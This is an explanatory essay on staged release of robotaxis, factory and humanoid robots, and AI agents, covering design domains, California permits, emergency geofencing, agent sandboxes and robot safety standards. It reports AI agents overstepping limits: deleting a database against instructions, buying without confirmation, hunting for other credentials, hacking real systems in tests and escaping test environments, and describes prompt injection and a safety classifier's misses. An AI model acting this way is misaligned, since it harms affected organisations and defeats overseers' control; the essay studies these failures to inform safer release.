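# Staged release of self-driving cars, robots and software agents

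## What is released in stages, and how the industries differ

Staged release means putting a system into use in steps, each wider or less supervised than the last. Between steps there is a release gate, a decision point with criteria and a person or body who can refuse. A company that gives a product to ten employees, then a thousand customers, then everyone has gone through three stages, but it has a release gate only if someone could have refused the next stage. Self-driving car companies have worked in stages for more than a decade. Robot makers do this site by site, and companies that sell AI agents have more recently adopted a looser version of staged release.

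An AI agent is a program built around a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks, from general-purpose agents, which take on an open-ended set of tasks with broad tools such as file editing, command execution and internet access. Its examples of general-purpose agents include Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw.

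Models and the products built on them can be released separately. An agent is a model plus the surrounding software that runs it in a loop and connects it to tools, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness and scaffold. The same model can be used in several products with very different powers, and a product can quickly gain a new tool without any change to its model. A robotaxi company releases the model and the product together, so this distinction rarely matters there. For agents, a careful release of the model gives little assurance about what happens once somebody connects it to a company's database.

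### The four cases

Robotaxis are the best-documented case. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has since driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Companies start with a trained employee behind the wheel, then drive without one in a limited area, and then open the service to paying riders, adding districts and weather conditions as they go. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits along the way. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the state kept automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more off its roads until 2026, when it opened the same kind of permit process to them.

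Industrial robots include arms that weld or pack and mobile machines that carry goods. They are released site by site, so the same model of arm can be in its last stage in one factory and its first in another. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives the example of a mobile robot that is validated for a mapped warehouse aisle with expected lighting, floors and worker traffic, but may not be validated at all for the loading dock next door. Engineers cap a robot's speed, torque and force when it works around people.

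Humanoid robots pose the same physical dangers, but they are marketed more like general-purpose agents because their makers want one machine to do many jobs. A cautious maker starts with a single repeated task in a customer's plant, with the maker's staff close by. The last planned stage is varied work in homes, around untrained people, including children.

The two main kinds of software agent so far are coding agents, which write, change and run programs, and browser agents, which click and type on websites. A developer typically tries an agent on its own staff, then offers it to a limited group as a research preview, which is an early release labelled as unfinished, and finally sells it to everyone. A second scale is how much the agent does before a person has to approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the user, and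 treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. Many products let users change that role in the settings. Unlike robotaxi passengers, these users can therefore move an agent to a less supervised stage in a few seconds, on a single machine, without the developer deciding anything.

| Case | First stage | Last stage | Who can refuse the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis and trucks | Trained driver aboard, few vehicles, chosen roads | Paying riders or freight, nobody at the wheel | The firm and, in California, the state |
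| Industrial robots | Guarded cell, reduced speed | Full production, sometimes beside workers | Mostly the site's operator |
| Humanoids | One task in a plant, maker's staff at hand | Varied work in homes (for most makers still a goal) | Mostly the maker and its customer |
| Software agents | Staff or research preview, frequent approvals | Any customer, long stretches without approval | Mostly the developer, then the user |

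### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms come from self-driving vehicles. The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. A car designed for dry city streets by day is outside its domain on a motorway at night, even if it could drive well there. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the car drive and takes over when needed. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of rules that the state adopted in April, having a person aboard to monitor the car does not affect whether it legally counts as autonomous. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during testing, for any reason; most are not crashes or similar events. Rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver in the vehicle.

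People can help a self-driving car from a distance in two ways, which outsiders often confuse. In remote assistance, a person responds to a request from the car or gives advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed and suggesting a way round, while the car still does its own steering and braking. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the person steers and brakes in real time, so a dropped connection leaves the car without a driver rather than just without advice. California requires remote drivers to hold a licence for that class of vehicle.

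When a trip cannot go on, the vehicle moves to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked at the kerb. Before the vehicle makes any such trips, the company may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to explain why test results are relevant to that use, so the results alone are not enough.

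A few more terms apply to software agents. A permission prompt is a message in which an agent asks its user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that are meant to redirect an agent that reads it. For example, a hotel listing might contain invisible text telling a browser agent to forward the user's messages. Rollback returns users to an earlier version of a system after a fault is found, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version already did, such as sending emails.

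### The comparison between vehicles and agents

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety agency, made an early comparison between driving software and language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). Cummings argued that both produce statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict, so regulators should define reasonable operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly. The essay still distinguished them by the harm they can do, since a language model may give you nonsense but a car can kill you. That distinction has since become less clear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which made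 a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Khlaaf (2023) proposed applying the operational design domain to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) extends the domain to cover what a system is authorized to do as well as what it can physically do. For example, a robot able to cross a crowded hospital corridor stays out during hours when hospital policy bars it.

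Other writers borrowed the car industry's six levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to full automation under all conditions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts that scale to agents. Levels are useful labels but easily mistaken for stages. A level describes how work is split between human and machine, while a stage is a decision to release a system to a given extent. A firm can move from one level to the next without having to pass a check first.

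*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) comes closer to describing a release process. It is explicitly modeled on self-driving cars and has four steps: the agent advises, then shares the work, then carries out limited tasks under human review, then works more independently within auditable rules. Each move to the next step is supposed to be based on demonstrated reliability. The paper offers a customer-service email agent as an illustration, not an empirical evaluation. International discussion of agent safety in 2026 produced a similar principle called validated deployment. It calls for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the range of things it can do, and it covers updates and withdrawals as well as the first launch. This is a sound description of what release criteria should cover,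 but it leaves open who decides whether an agent meets them.

Cars serve as the model mainly because they took so long to become reliable. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect drive in an early Waymo demonstration around 2014, and a decade of work followed. Karpathy calls this a "march of nines" because each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same effort. Five years at Tesla added perhaps two or three nines. He thinks serious software has the same problem, since one mistake can expose millions of people's records. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that more driving produced better data, which in turn improved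 the driving, but safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this for agents that book travel or serve customers. Consistent with this, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models and 24 months of releases.

The ease of changing and copying software counts against the model. Patel suggested to Karpathy that another copy of an agent costs far less than another car, and that language models already have much of the common sense that driving teams had to build by hand, so moving to a new task might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy agreed with the first point but doubted the second. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that physical AI, unlike software, has no "click reboot",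 and you live with the consequences.

The objection is right about speed, and it weakens the analogy in a way its proponents may not want, because part of the car industry's apparent caution comes from the price of cars. Karpathy said, roughly, that Waymo's fleet was small because the vehicles were not yet economical. A software firm can go from a thousand users to a million in an afternoon, so any slowdown has to be deliberate. Rebooting an agent clears its session but does not undo changes to outside systems, such as the Replit customer's database.

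### Six questions for each practice

The analogy has to be judged one practice at a time. For example, counting miles might carry over to agents even if geofencing does not. Six questions help to decide which practices carry over.

1. Is the domain bounded? A robotaxi's map has an edge, although, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can list every situation inside it. Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, risk assessment of a general model becomes intractable, and notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, never aircraft in general. The proposed remedy is a separate assessment for each use. That suits an agent that only processes invoices. With a general-purpose agent the customer often picks the use after release, and the boundary has to come from permissions.

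2. Can exposure be counted? Exposure is the amount of use against which to set the failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show why it matters with Californian test data from 2017 to 2019: Waymo had the most disengagements of four companies and the fewest per mile. For agents they suggest task-hours or tool calls, a tool call being one use of a program or service by the agent. Records of that kind are rare. The unit is also rougher than a mile, since reading a file and deleting one both count as a single call.

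3. Is there a safe way to stop? A car can pull over, though even that has costs: Cummings describes 20 Cruise robotaxis that lost contact with their operations centre and jammed traffic. A two-legged robot may fall if someone cuts its power. An agent stops at once, but perhaps halfway through moving a database, with some records in the old place and some in the new. For some tasks no equivalent of the kerb exists unless somebody builds one beforehand.

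4. Do failures come one at a time or all at once? Human drivers make their mistakes separately. A fleet shares its software, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recounts Waymo's December 2025 recall over a fault that could send its cars past stopped school buses. Agents have the same weakness, and it undermines a popular safeguard, the use of one agent to check another. If two independent checkers each miss one error in a hundred, together they miss one in ten thousand. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes that multiplication invalid. Prompt injection adds an attacker who can plant one text for every agent that reads it.

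5. Does the tested version stay the same? For Pan and colleagues, a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy means retesting whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. Car makers update their software too. The ease of changing software, the best argument for moving faster with agents, is here the main difficulty: by the time a firm has gathered enough experience to justify the next stage, it may be running a different product. The surroundings can also shift under unchanged software, as when a fleet moves to a city with unfamiliar buses, or a website moves its "delete" button.

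6. Can someone outside the firm see harm and refuse the next stage? A crash happens on a public street, with witnesses. California's regulator can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. An agent's mistake usually happens inside a customer's account. The customer may not notice it, or may notice and prefer to keep quiet, and the developer may be the only party with logs from enough customers to see a pattern.

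## Limiting where a vehicle or agent may act

Companies usually start an unproven machine in a limited environment. For robotaxis, this environment is called the operational design domain, which California regulates in unusual detail. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, requires a maker to describe the domain in its permit application and certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. An instruction to stay in San Francisco would not meet that standard if a routing error could still take the car to Oakland.

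### The items of a driving domain

The most familiar limit is on the area. A company names the places where its cars will drive and gives the local authorities a list of every public road involved, the start date, and the days and hours of service. Road type is specified separately because one district may contain both quiet streets and a freeway, where a stopped car is in far more danger. Road limits are tightest for trucks, which may use only specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They must also stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots, fuel stations and similar sites.

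Speed is also limited, but a company needs new approval only if it raises the maximum by more than 15 miles per hour. Raising it from 35 to 50 would not trigger a review on grounds of speed, even though a car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 50 as at 35.

The maker has to identify the conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, which may include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones. It also has to describe how a car will react when it meets one, for example by moving out of the traffic lanes and stopping. The permit covers particular days and hours, so a company approved for daytime service cannot start driving at night under the same permit.

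To add an area, a road type or new hours, or to lift one of the listed conditions, the company must submit an updated safety case to the California DMV. For ordinary cars, it also needs at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain. The DMV's January 2026 draft of the separate testing rules would require manufacturers to begin testing in controlled conditions that simulate each domain as closely as practicable.

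Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A company can check the area, road type and hours before a trip begins. But fog can roll in during a ride, and a road crew can close a lane overnight, so the car itself has to detect when it has reached the edge of its domain. Problems are probably more likely with these changing conditions than with a fixed boundary on a map.

### How Waymo widened its domain

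Waymo launched its fully autonomous service in the Phoenix area in 2020. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats its original readiness analysis before it enters a new area, adopts a new vehicle or installs a software update that affects safety. In California it also needed permission to carry passengers. Waymo lists four approvals in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission. The first, in July 2019, was for a pilot with drivers aboard. Two more followed in February and November 2022, and the last, in August 2023, was for driverless deployment.

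Waymo's service area then grew faster. By July 2026 the company was expanding to more cities, including San Diego and Las Vegas, according to KFBK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). It had also added freeways, but on 17 November 2026 the California DMV ordered it off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury before anyone can finish investigating it.

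The freeway was on the map, but the cars had to recognize the temporary road works as they approached them. Because the permit lists road type separately, the DMV could withdraw permission for freeways without cancelling the whole permit.

A blackout had exposed a similar gap a year earlier. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. In a letter to the state quoted by KQED, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote, "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." The criticism applies to fixed domains in general.

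### Emergency geofencing

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California, such as dispatchers, firefighters and police officers, have been able to restrict where robotaxis may go while the cars are on the road. An official sends the robotaxi company a message that marks off an area by street address, intersection or coordinates, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official sets how long the restriction lasts and can extend it. During a gas leak, for example, a dispatcher can close the surrounding blocks to every robotaxi without having to find and turn away each car.

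The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but this deadline does not apply to emptying the zone, and a car boxed in behind a fire engine may take much longer to get out. The January draft still contains older wording that closed the zone to autonomous vehicles until the agency reopened it. The adopted text instead requires the company to issue a direction for a set time. The California DMV's public announcement is firmer than the text. It says cars inside the zone must exit and mentions permit restrictions or suspension for violations.

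An emergency zone helps only if somebody declares it and the cars can still move. During the blackout, a message could have kept more cars out of the dark districts, but it would not have moved those already stalled. California has since added a penalty that companies will pay if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A city can also set limits in advance for predictable events. San Francisco restricted autonomous vehicles during Fleet Week in October 2026, and KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the restrictions on lessons from the Fourth of July.

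### Users, access and actions

A developer can't confine a software agent to certain streets and must instead limit who may use it, what it may access, and what it may do without asking. People often call all of these "limited release", which makes it easy to miss how differently they work.

The simplest limit on users is a waitlist. Anthropic first gave its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 people. A developer can also vet organisations and give them a version that others cannot have. Anthropic has gone furthest with this in its Fable and Mythos models. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, had strictly limited distribution from April 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes the two versions of one base model that followed in June: Fable, with conservative safeguards for general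 use, and Mythos, without some of those restrictions, for a small group of partners.

The release of 9 November 2026 kept this arrangement. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The split lets a security firm do work that Fable's safeguards might block, without offering the same abilities to everyone. Such safeguards also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced these false alarms.

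Anthropic gives the less restricted model to the smaller, vetted group, which reverses the usual order of a staged release. With robotaxis, the first passengers from outside the company get the most restricted service. Anthropic's order makes sense if the main danger is a malicious user, but it protects much less against mistakes an agent makes while working for an honest user. Anthropic learns from vetting who wants the model and why, but not which files, websites and networks the model will encounter.

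Developers can limit a software agent's access by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the computer or the network. They can also confine an agent to one project folder. For a browser agent, they can require permission for each site and block whole categories of site, such as financial services. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a looser boundary for its coding agent. By default, the system treats only the code repository in which the user is working as trusted. A company can add its own cloud storage or internal services to the trusted list.

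In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes later. A second model, called a classifier, judges whether the user authorized other actions, including shell commands and web requests. More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or turning off logs. When a user switches the mode on, the software also drops known blanket permissions to run any code, since those would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

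Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones, though the second figure is rough because it rests on only about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A filter like this is a much weaker limit than a car's inability to drive outside its domain. A sandbox comes closer to the car's standard, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

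### Why a list of users is not a map

Restricting a self-driving car to certain streets limits the situations it can encounter. If a company keeps its cars on slow city streets, they will never have to merge onto a freeway, however many passengers they carry, and its engineers can drive every street beforehand. Restricting a general-purpose agent to 1,000 users does not limit its situations in the same way. Each user has a different inbox, different accounts and a different idea of what the agent is for, and any of them may send it to a web page that nobody at the developer has seen.

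Limiting the number of users also does not prevent rare events for long. If one task in 10,000 takes an agent to a page with a prompt injection, a thousand users who each give it ten tasks a day will send it to such a page about once a day. With a million users, this would happen more often and hurt more people, but the agent faces the same kind of danger from the first day.

A cap on users amounts to a cap on fleet size, which is separate from the domain in California's rules. A small pilot limits the total damage and gives the developer time to study the logs before more people join, but it is not evidence that the agent has been working in easy conditions.

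The contrast isn't absolute, because the blackout and the fireworks both happened inside the mapped area, though they were unusual conditions in places Waymo knew well. An agent encounters nearly everything the way a car encounters weather, in the middle of the task, and has to recognize it then. Limiting the agent's access can reduce this problem somewhat. An agent that reads invoices from one folder and has no network connection can't open a malicious website, but it may still open a malicious invoice. Limiting an agent to approved websites has the same weakness, because strangers can post on many of them.

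Credentials can also give an agent access to more systems than anyone intended. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such a token could open systems far outside the project folder. A robot arm inside a fence cannot extend its reach this way. An agent's practical boundary therefore includes every password and key it can find and everything they unlock, so a list of approved folders describes a much smaller domain than the real one.

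### A boundary that nobody had checked

In 2026 several AI developers learned that a stated limit on where an agent can act may not be in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests.

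Nobody noticed the failures at the time, so everyone involved kept trusting the boundary for months after it first failed. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching old transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the earliest case, from January, only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

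Developers can't rely on a capable agent to notice the mistake and stop. One model did stop after concluding that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the network could reach it. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later also blamed the models, which had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of the worst case, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the failure rate is still too high for a safety boundary.

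I think falsely telling the model it was offline made things worse. The instruction could not block a connection, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as acceptable targets, because the model could explain anything it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also that a model should behave well when isolation fails.

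Other cases that summer show that a correct configuration is not always enough. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Checking the network settings would not have helped, because the access was intentional and the limits on what the model should do with it failed.

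A basic test of a boundary is simple. Before the agent starts, and again after every change to the setup, somebody tries to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirms that the attempt fails. Testing whether a strong agent can break out is harder, because it needs people or other agents to try to do so. Robotaxi rules are an imperfect model for this testing. The test miles California requires show how a car drives inside its domain, but the claim that the car cannot leave rests largely on the manufacturer's certification.

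### What carries over to agents

The written domain transfers well, as long as it describes access and actions instead of users. So does the rule that specific changes need fresh approval. California's list of changes has fairly natural counterparts for an agent:

| Change that sends a car maker back to the DMV | A comparable change for an agent |
|---|---|
| New geographic area | New website, account or data store |
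| New road type | New kind of tool, such as running commands as well as reading files |
| More than 15 mph added to top speed | Many more actions, or much more money, before a check |
| Lifting a restricted condition | Unblocking a category of site |
| New days or hours | Running overnight with nobody watching |
| New vehicle model | New underlying AI model |

A developer could adopt such a list for its own products now, but customers make many of these changes themselves, so they would have to do part of the review.

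A software agent can meet the standard of a vehicle that is incapable of leaving its domain only if something outside the model enforces the limit, such as a sandbox, a blocked network connection or a missing password. An instruction in the prompt is not enough. Narrow agents are easier to limit in this way. The more a general-purpose agent needs open access to the web and to its user's accounts, the fewer such limits can be imposed, and the more its safety depends on filters and on the model's own behaviour.

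Emergency geofencing may be the most promising vehicle practice to copy for software agents. If attackers plant a prompt injection on a popular website, a developer could block that site for all its agents within minutes, without having to move any vehicles out of a crowded area. An agent halfway through a task would still need a safe place to stop, and copies running on customers' own machines would have to accept the order. Someone would also need the authority to issue it. California gave that authority to specified kinds of public officials and required companies to set up a channel for them within 30 business days of a request. A software version would need the same groundwork before the first emergency, including a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones.

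## Bringing robots into workplaces and homes

A robot arm usually works inside a testable boundary, such as a fence bolted to the floor with a gate that stops the machine when it opens. Factories check the boundary of every installation during commissioning, the process that takes a robot from delivery to approved daily use. Makers of humanoids now sell to the same factories, but commissioning suits their machines poorly. Some makers also plan to sell to households, which have no commissioning process.

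### Commissioning a robot arm

The main safety standard for this work is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's maker and treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), since an arm can't do a job until it has a gripper and something to pick up. Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working installation, and according to ANSI, the American standards body, it covers everything from design and commissioning to disposal. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* explains that in Part 2 a robot application is the arm together with its tool, program, workpiece and intended use, and a robot cell is that application with its safeguards in place.

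Suppose a foundry wants a robot arm to lift hot castings out of a press and lay them on a conveyor. The integrator starts with a risk assessment of the whole installation, listing everyone who will come near it and why: the operator, the cleaner, the technician who frees a jammed casting. For each task the integrator estimates how badly someone could get hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The foundry has to supply details only it knows, such as how often the press jams.

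An assessment of a robot arm alone would miss hazards created by the equipment around it. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts a death in 1984, when a robot that removed parts from a die-casting machine trapped an operator against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier. The danger came from the gap between the robot and the bar, neither of which would have looked especially dangerous by itself.

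The integrator then chooses safeguards in a set order, starting with design changes that remove a danger, such as a slower arm or a rounded tool. Guards and sensors come next. Warning signs and training come last because they depend on people remembering them.

Two rounds of testing follow. ISO 10218 requires the integrator to verify and validate the safeguards, and the contract with the customer usually specifies where and when this happens. The factory acceptance test takes place at the integrator's workshop, with the customer's engineers watching. The testers open the gate while the arm is at full speed, press every stop button, and cut the air supply to see whether the gripper drops its casting. Faults are cheap to fix at this point because production doesn't depend on the cell yet.

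The site acceptance test repeats much of this on the customer's floor, after the integrator has taken the cell apart, shipped it and rebuilt it. The fence may now stand 20 centimetres closer to the arm, or afternoon sun may blind a sensor. The first movements are slow. A technician who has to work inside the fence uses a manual mode that caps the arm at 250 millimetres per second, and holds a switch that stops the arm if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in fright. The team next runs the program without castings, then with them, and goes to full speed only when everyone is outside the fence.

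At handover the integrator gives the customer a manual for the whole cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists what belongs in it, including the intended use, the limits of the robot's motion, initial set-up and recommendations for training. A factory that buys the parts and builds its own cell has to meet Part 2 as well, because the requirements apply to whoever does the integration. From then on the employer has to train staff, inspect the guards and keep people from bypassing them.

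The customer can refuse to sign at either test, so each is a release gate. A government inspector doesn't normally attend, but some warehouses add an outside check. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, robots in fulfilment centres like those of Amazon and the logistics company GXO must pass field audits by a test laboratory that the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, recognizes. These audits are in addition to the laboratory's earlier approval of Agility's humanoid, Digit, as a product.

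### Four kinds of safeguard

The oldest safeguard is the fenced cell. Earlier industrial robots are typically so large and fast that they have to be fenced off from workers (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Opening the gate in the fence trips a switch that stops the robot.

That switch is useful only if the stop works, so engineers build a safety-rated stop on separate, monitored circuits and calculate how often it could fail. A common rating for robots, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains.

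Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors, and the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. The integrator must calculate how far away the sensors need to detect the person by adding up how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops. ISO first published the method in a separate specification for collaborative robots, which the 2025 edition of the industrial robot safety standard absorbed, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*.

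Suppose the arm's tool is moving towards someone at 1 metre per second, the sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The two allowances at the end depend on the sensor, and the values here are only illustrative.

| What moves, or might | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person, walking towards the arm | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
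| The arm, before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The arm, while braking | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| A hand reaching ahead of the body, undetected | allowance | 0.85 m |
| Errors in the measured positions | allowance | 0.10 m |
| Total | | 1.84 m |

The robot accounts for only 0.25 metres of the total. Halving its speed and braking time reduces the distance to about 1.44 metres, mainly because the person has less time to walk.

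If the foundry fits a heavier gripper and the arm needs 0.5 seconds to brake instead of 0.3, the required distance grows to 2.26 metres. A scanner still set to 1.84 metres would trigger too late. This is why, when a tool, program, product or layout changes, the factory repeats the risk assessment and retests every safeguard that the change might affect.

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. The limits depend on the part of the body. ISO's specification for collaborative robots set them at 65 newtons for a steady squeeze on the face and 140 for the hand. They also depend on the tool, since an arm that is harmless with a rubber pad may cause injury with a screwdriver. For that reason, the 2025 edition treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, notes that Part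 2 has three times as many pages as its predecessor and a new clause on assessing contact between moving parts and operators.

### When stopping is not safe

All four safeguards depend on a robot being safe once it has stopped. This is mostly true of a bolted-down arm, but a humanoid balances by making constant small corrections with its motors, and it can fall on whoever is nearby if the motors lose power. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when they stand still.

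The next version of Agility's Digit robot, Digit 5, is about 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 22.7 kilograms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). In the worked example, a person 1.84 metres away was safe because the robot would stop before they reached it. But if a robot of Digit 5's height fell towards them after stopping, its head could land about 1.8 metres from its feet. A separation distance for humanoids therefore has to cover the fall as well as the stop, which would roughly double it in this example and take up a lot of warehouse floor.

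Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience that the humanoid industry lacked even the "easy big red button", as Tech Briefs reported. Agility has since added a Category 1 stop to Digit, a hand-held control for the customer's staff, and a separate safety computer that intervenes if the main one makes a bad decision. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says these measures were not enough to guarantee people's safety, so each Digit in the field works behind physical barriers.

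A Category 1 stop gives a humanoid robot time to lower itself before cutting its power. But the robot needs a charged battery and a working balance system to lower itself, and the balance system may have failed. If someone presses the button to keep a staggering robot from falling, it may fall anyway. Designers therefore can't rely on an off switch to prevent falls, but they can make falls less likely or less harmful, for instance by giving the robot a lighter body.

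In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot meant to work without barriers, and it plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. The robot is designed to detect people nearby and then avoid them, stop or sit down, and an independent safety controller on board should be able to intervene even without a network connection. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar machines on wheels. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but behind barriers. Those hours are evidence about balance and lifting but provide little evidence about working next to people, so removing the barriers starts a new stage with almost no relevant experience.

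### Rules still in progress

ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean finishing in 2028. By June 2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft for comment, an early stage when requirements can still change a great deal. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

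The draft covers only the robot itself. A later second part will address integrating it into a workplace, so for some years a factory may have rules for the humanoid as an incomplete machine but none written for the finished installation. The draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a remote operator. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

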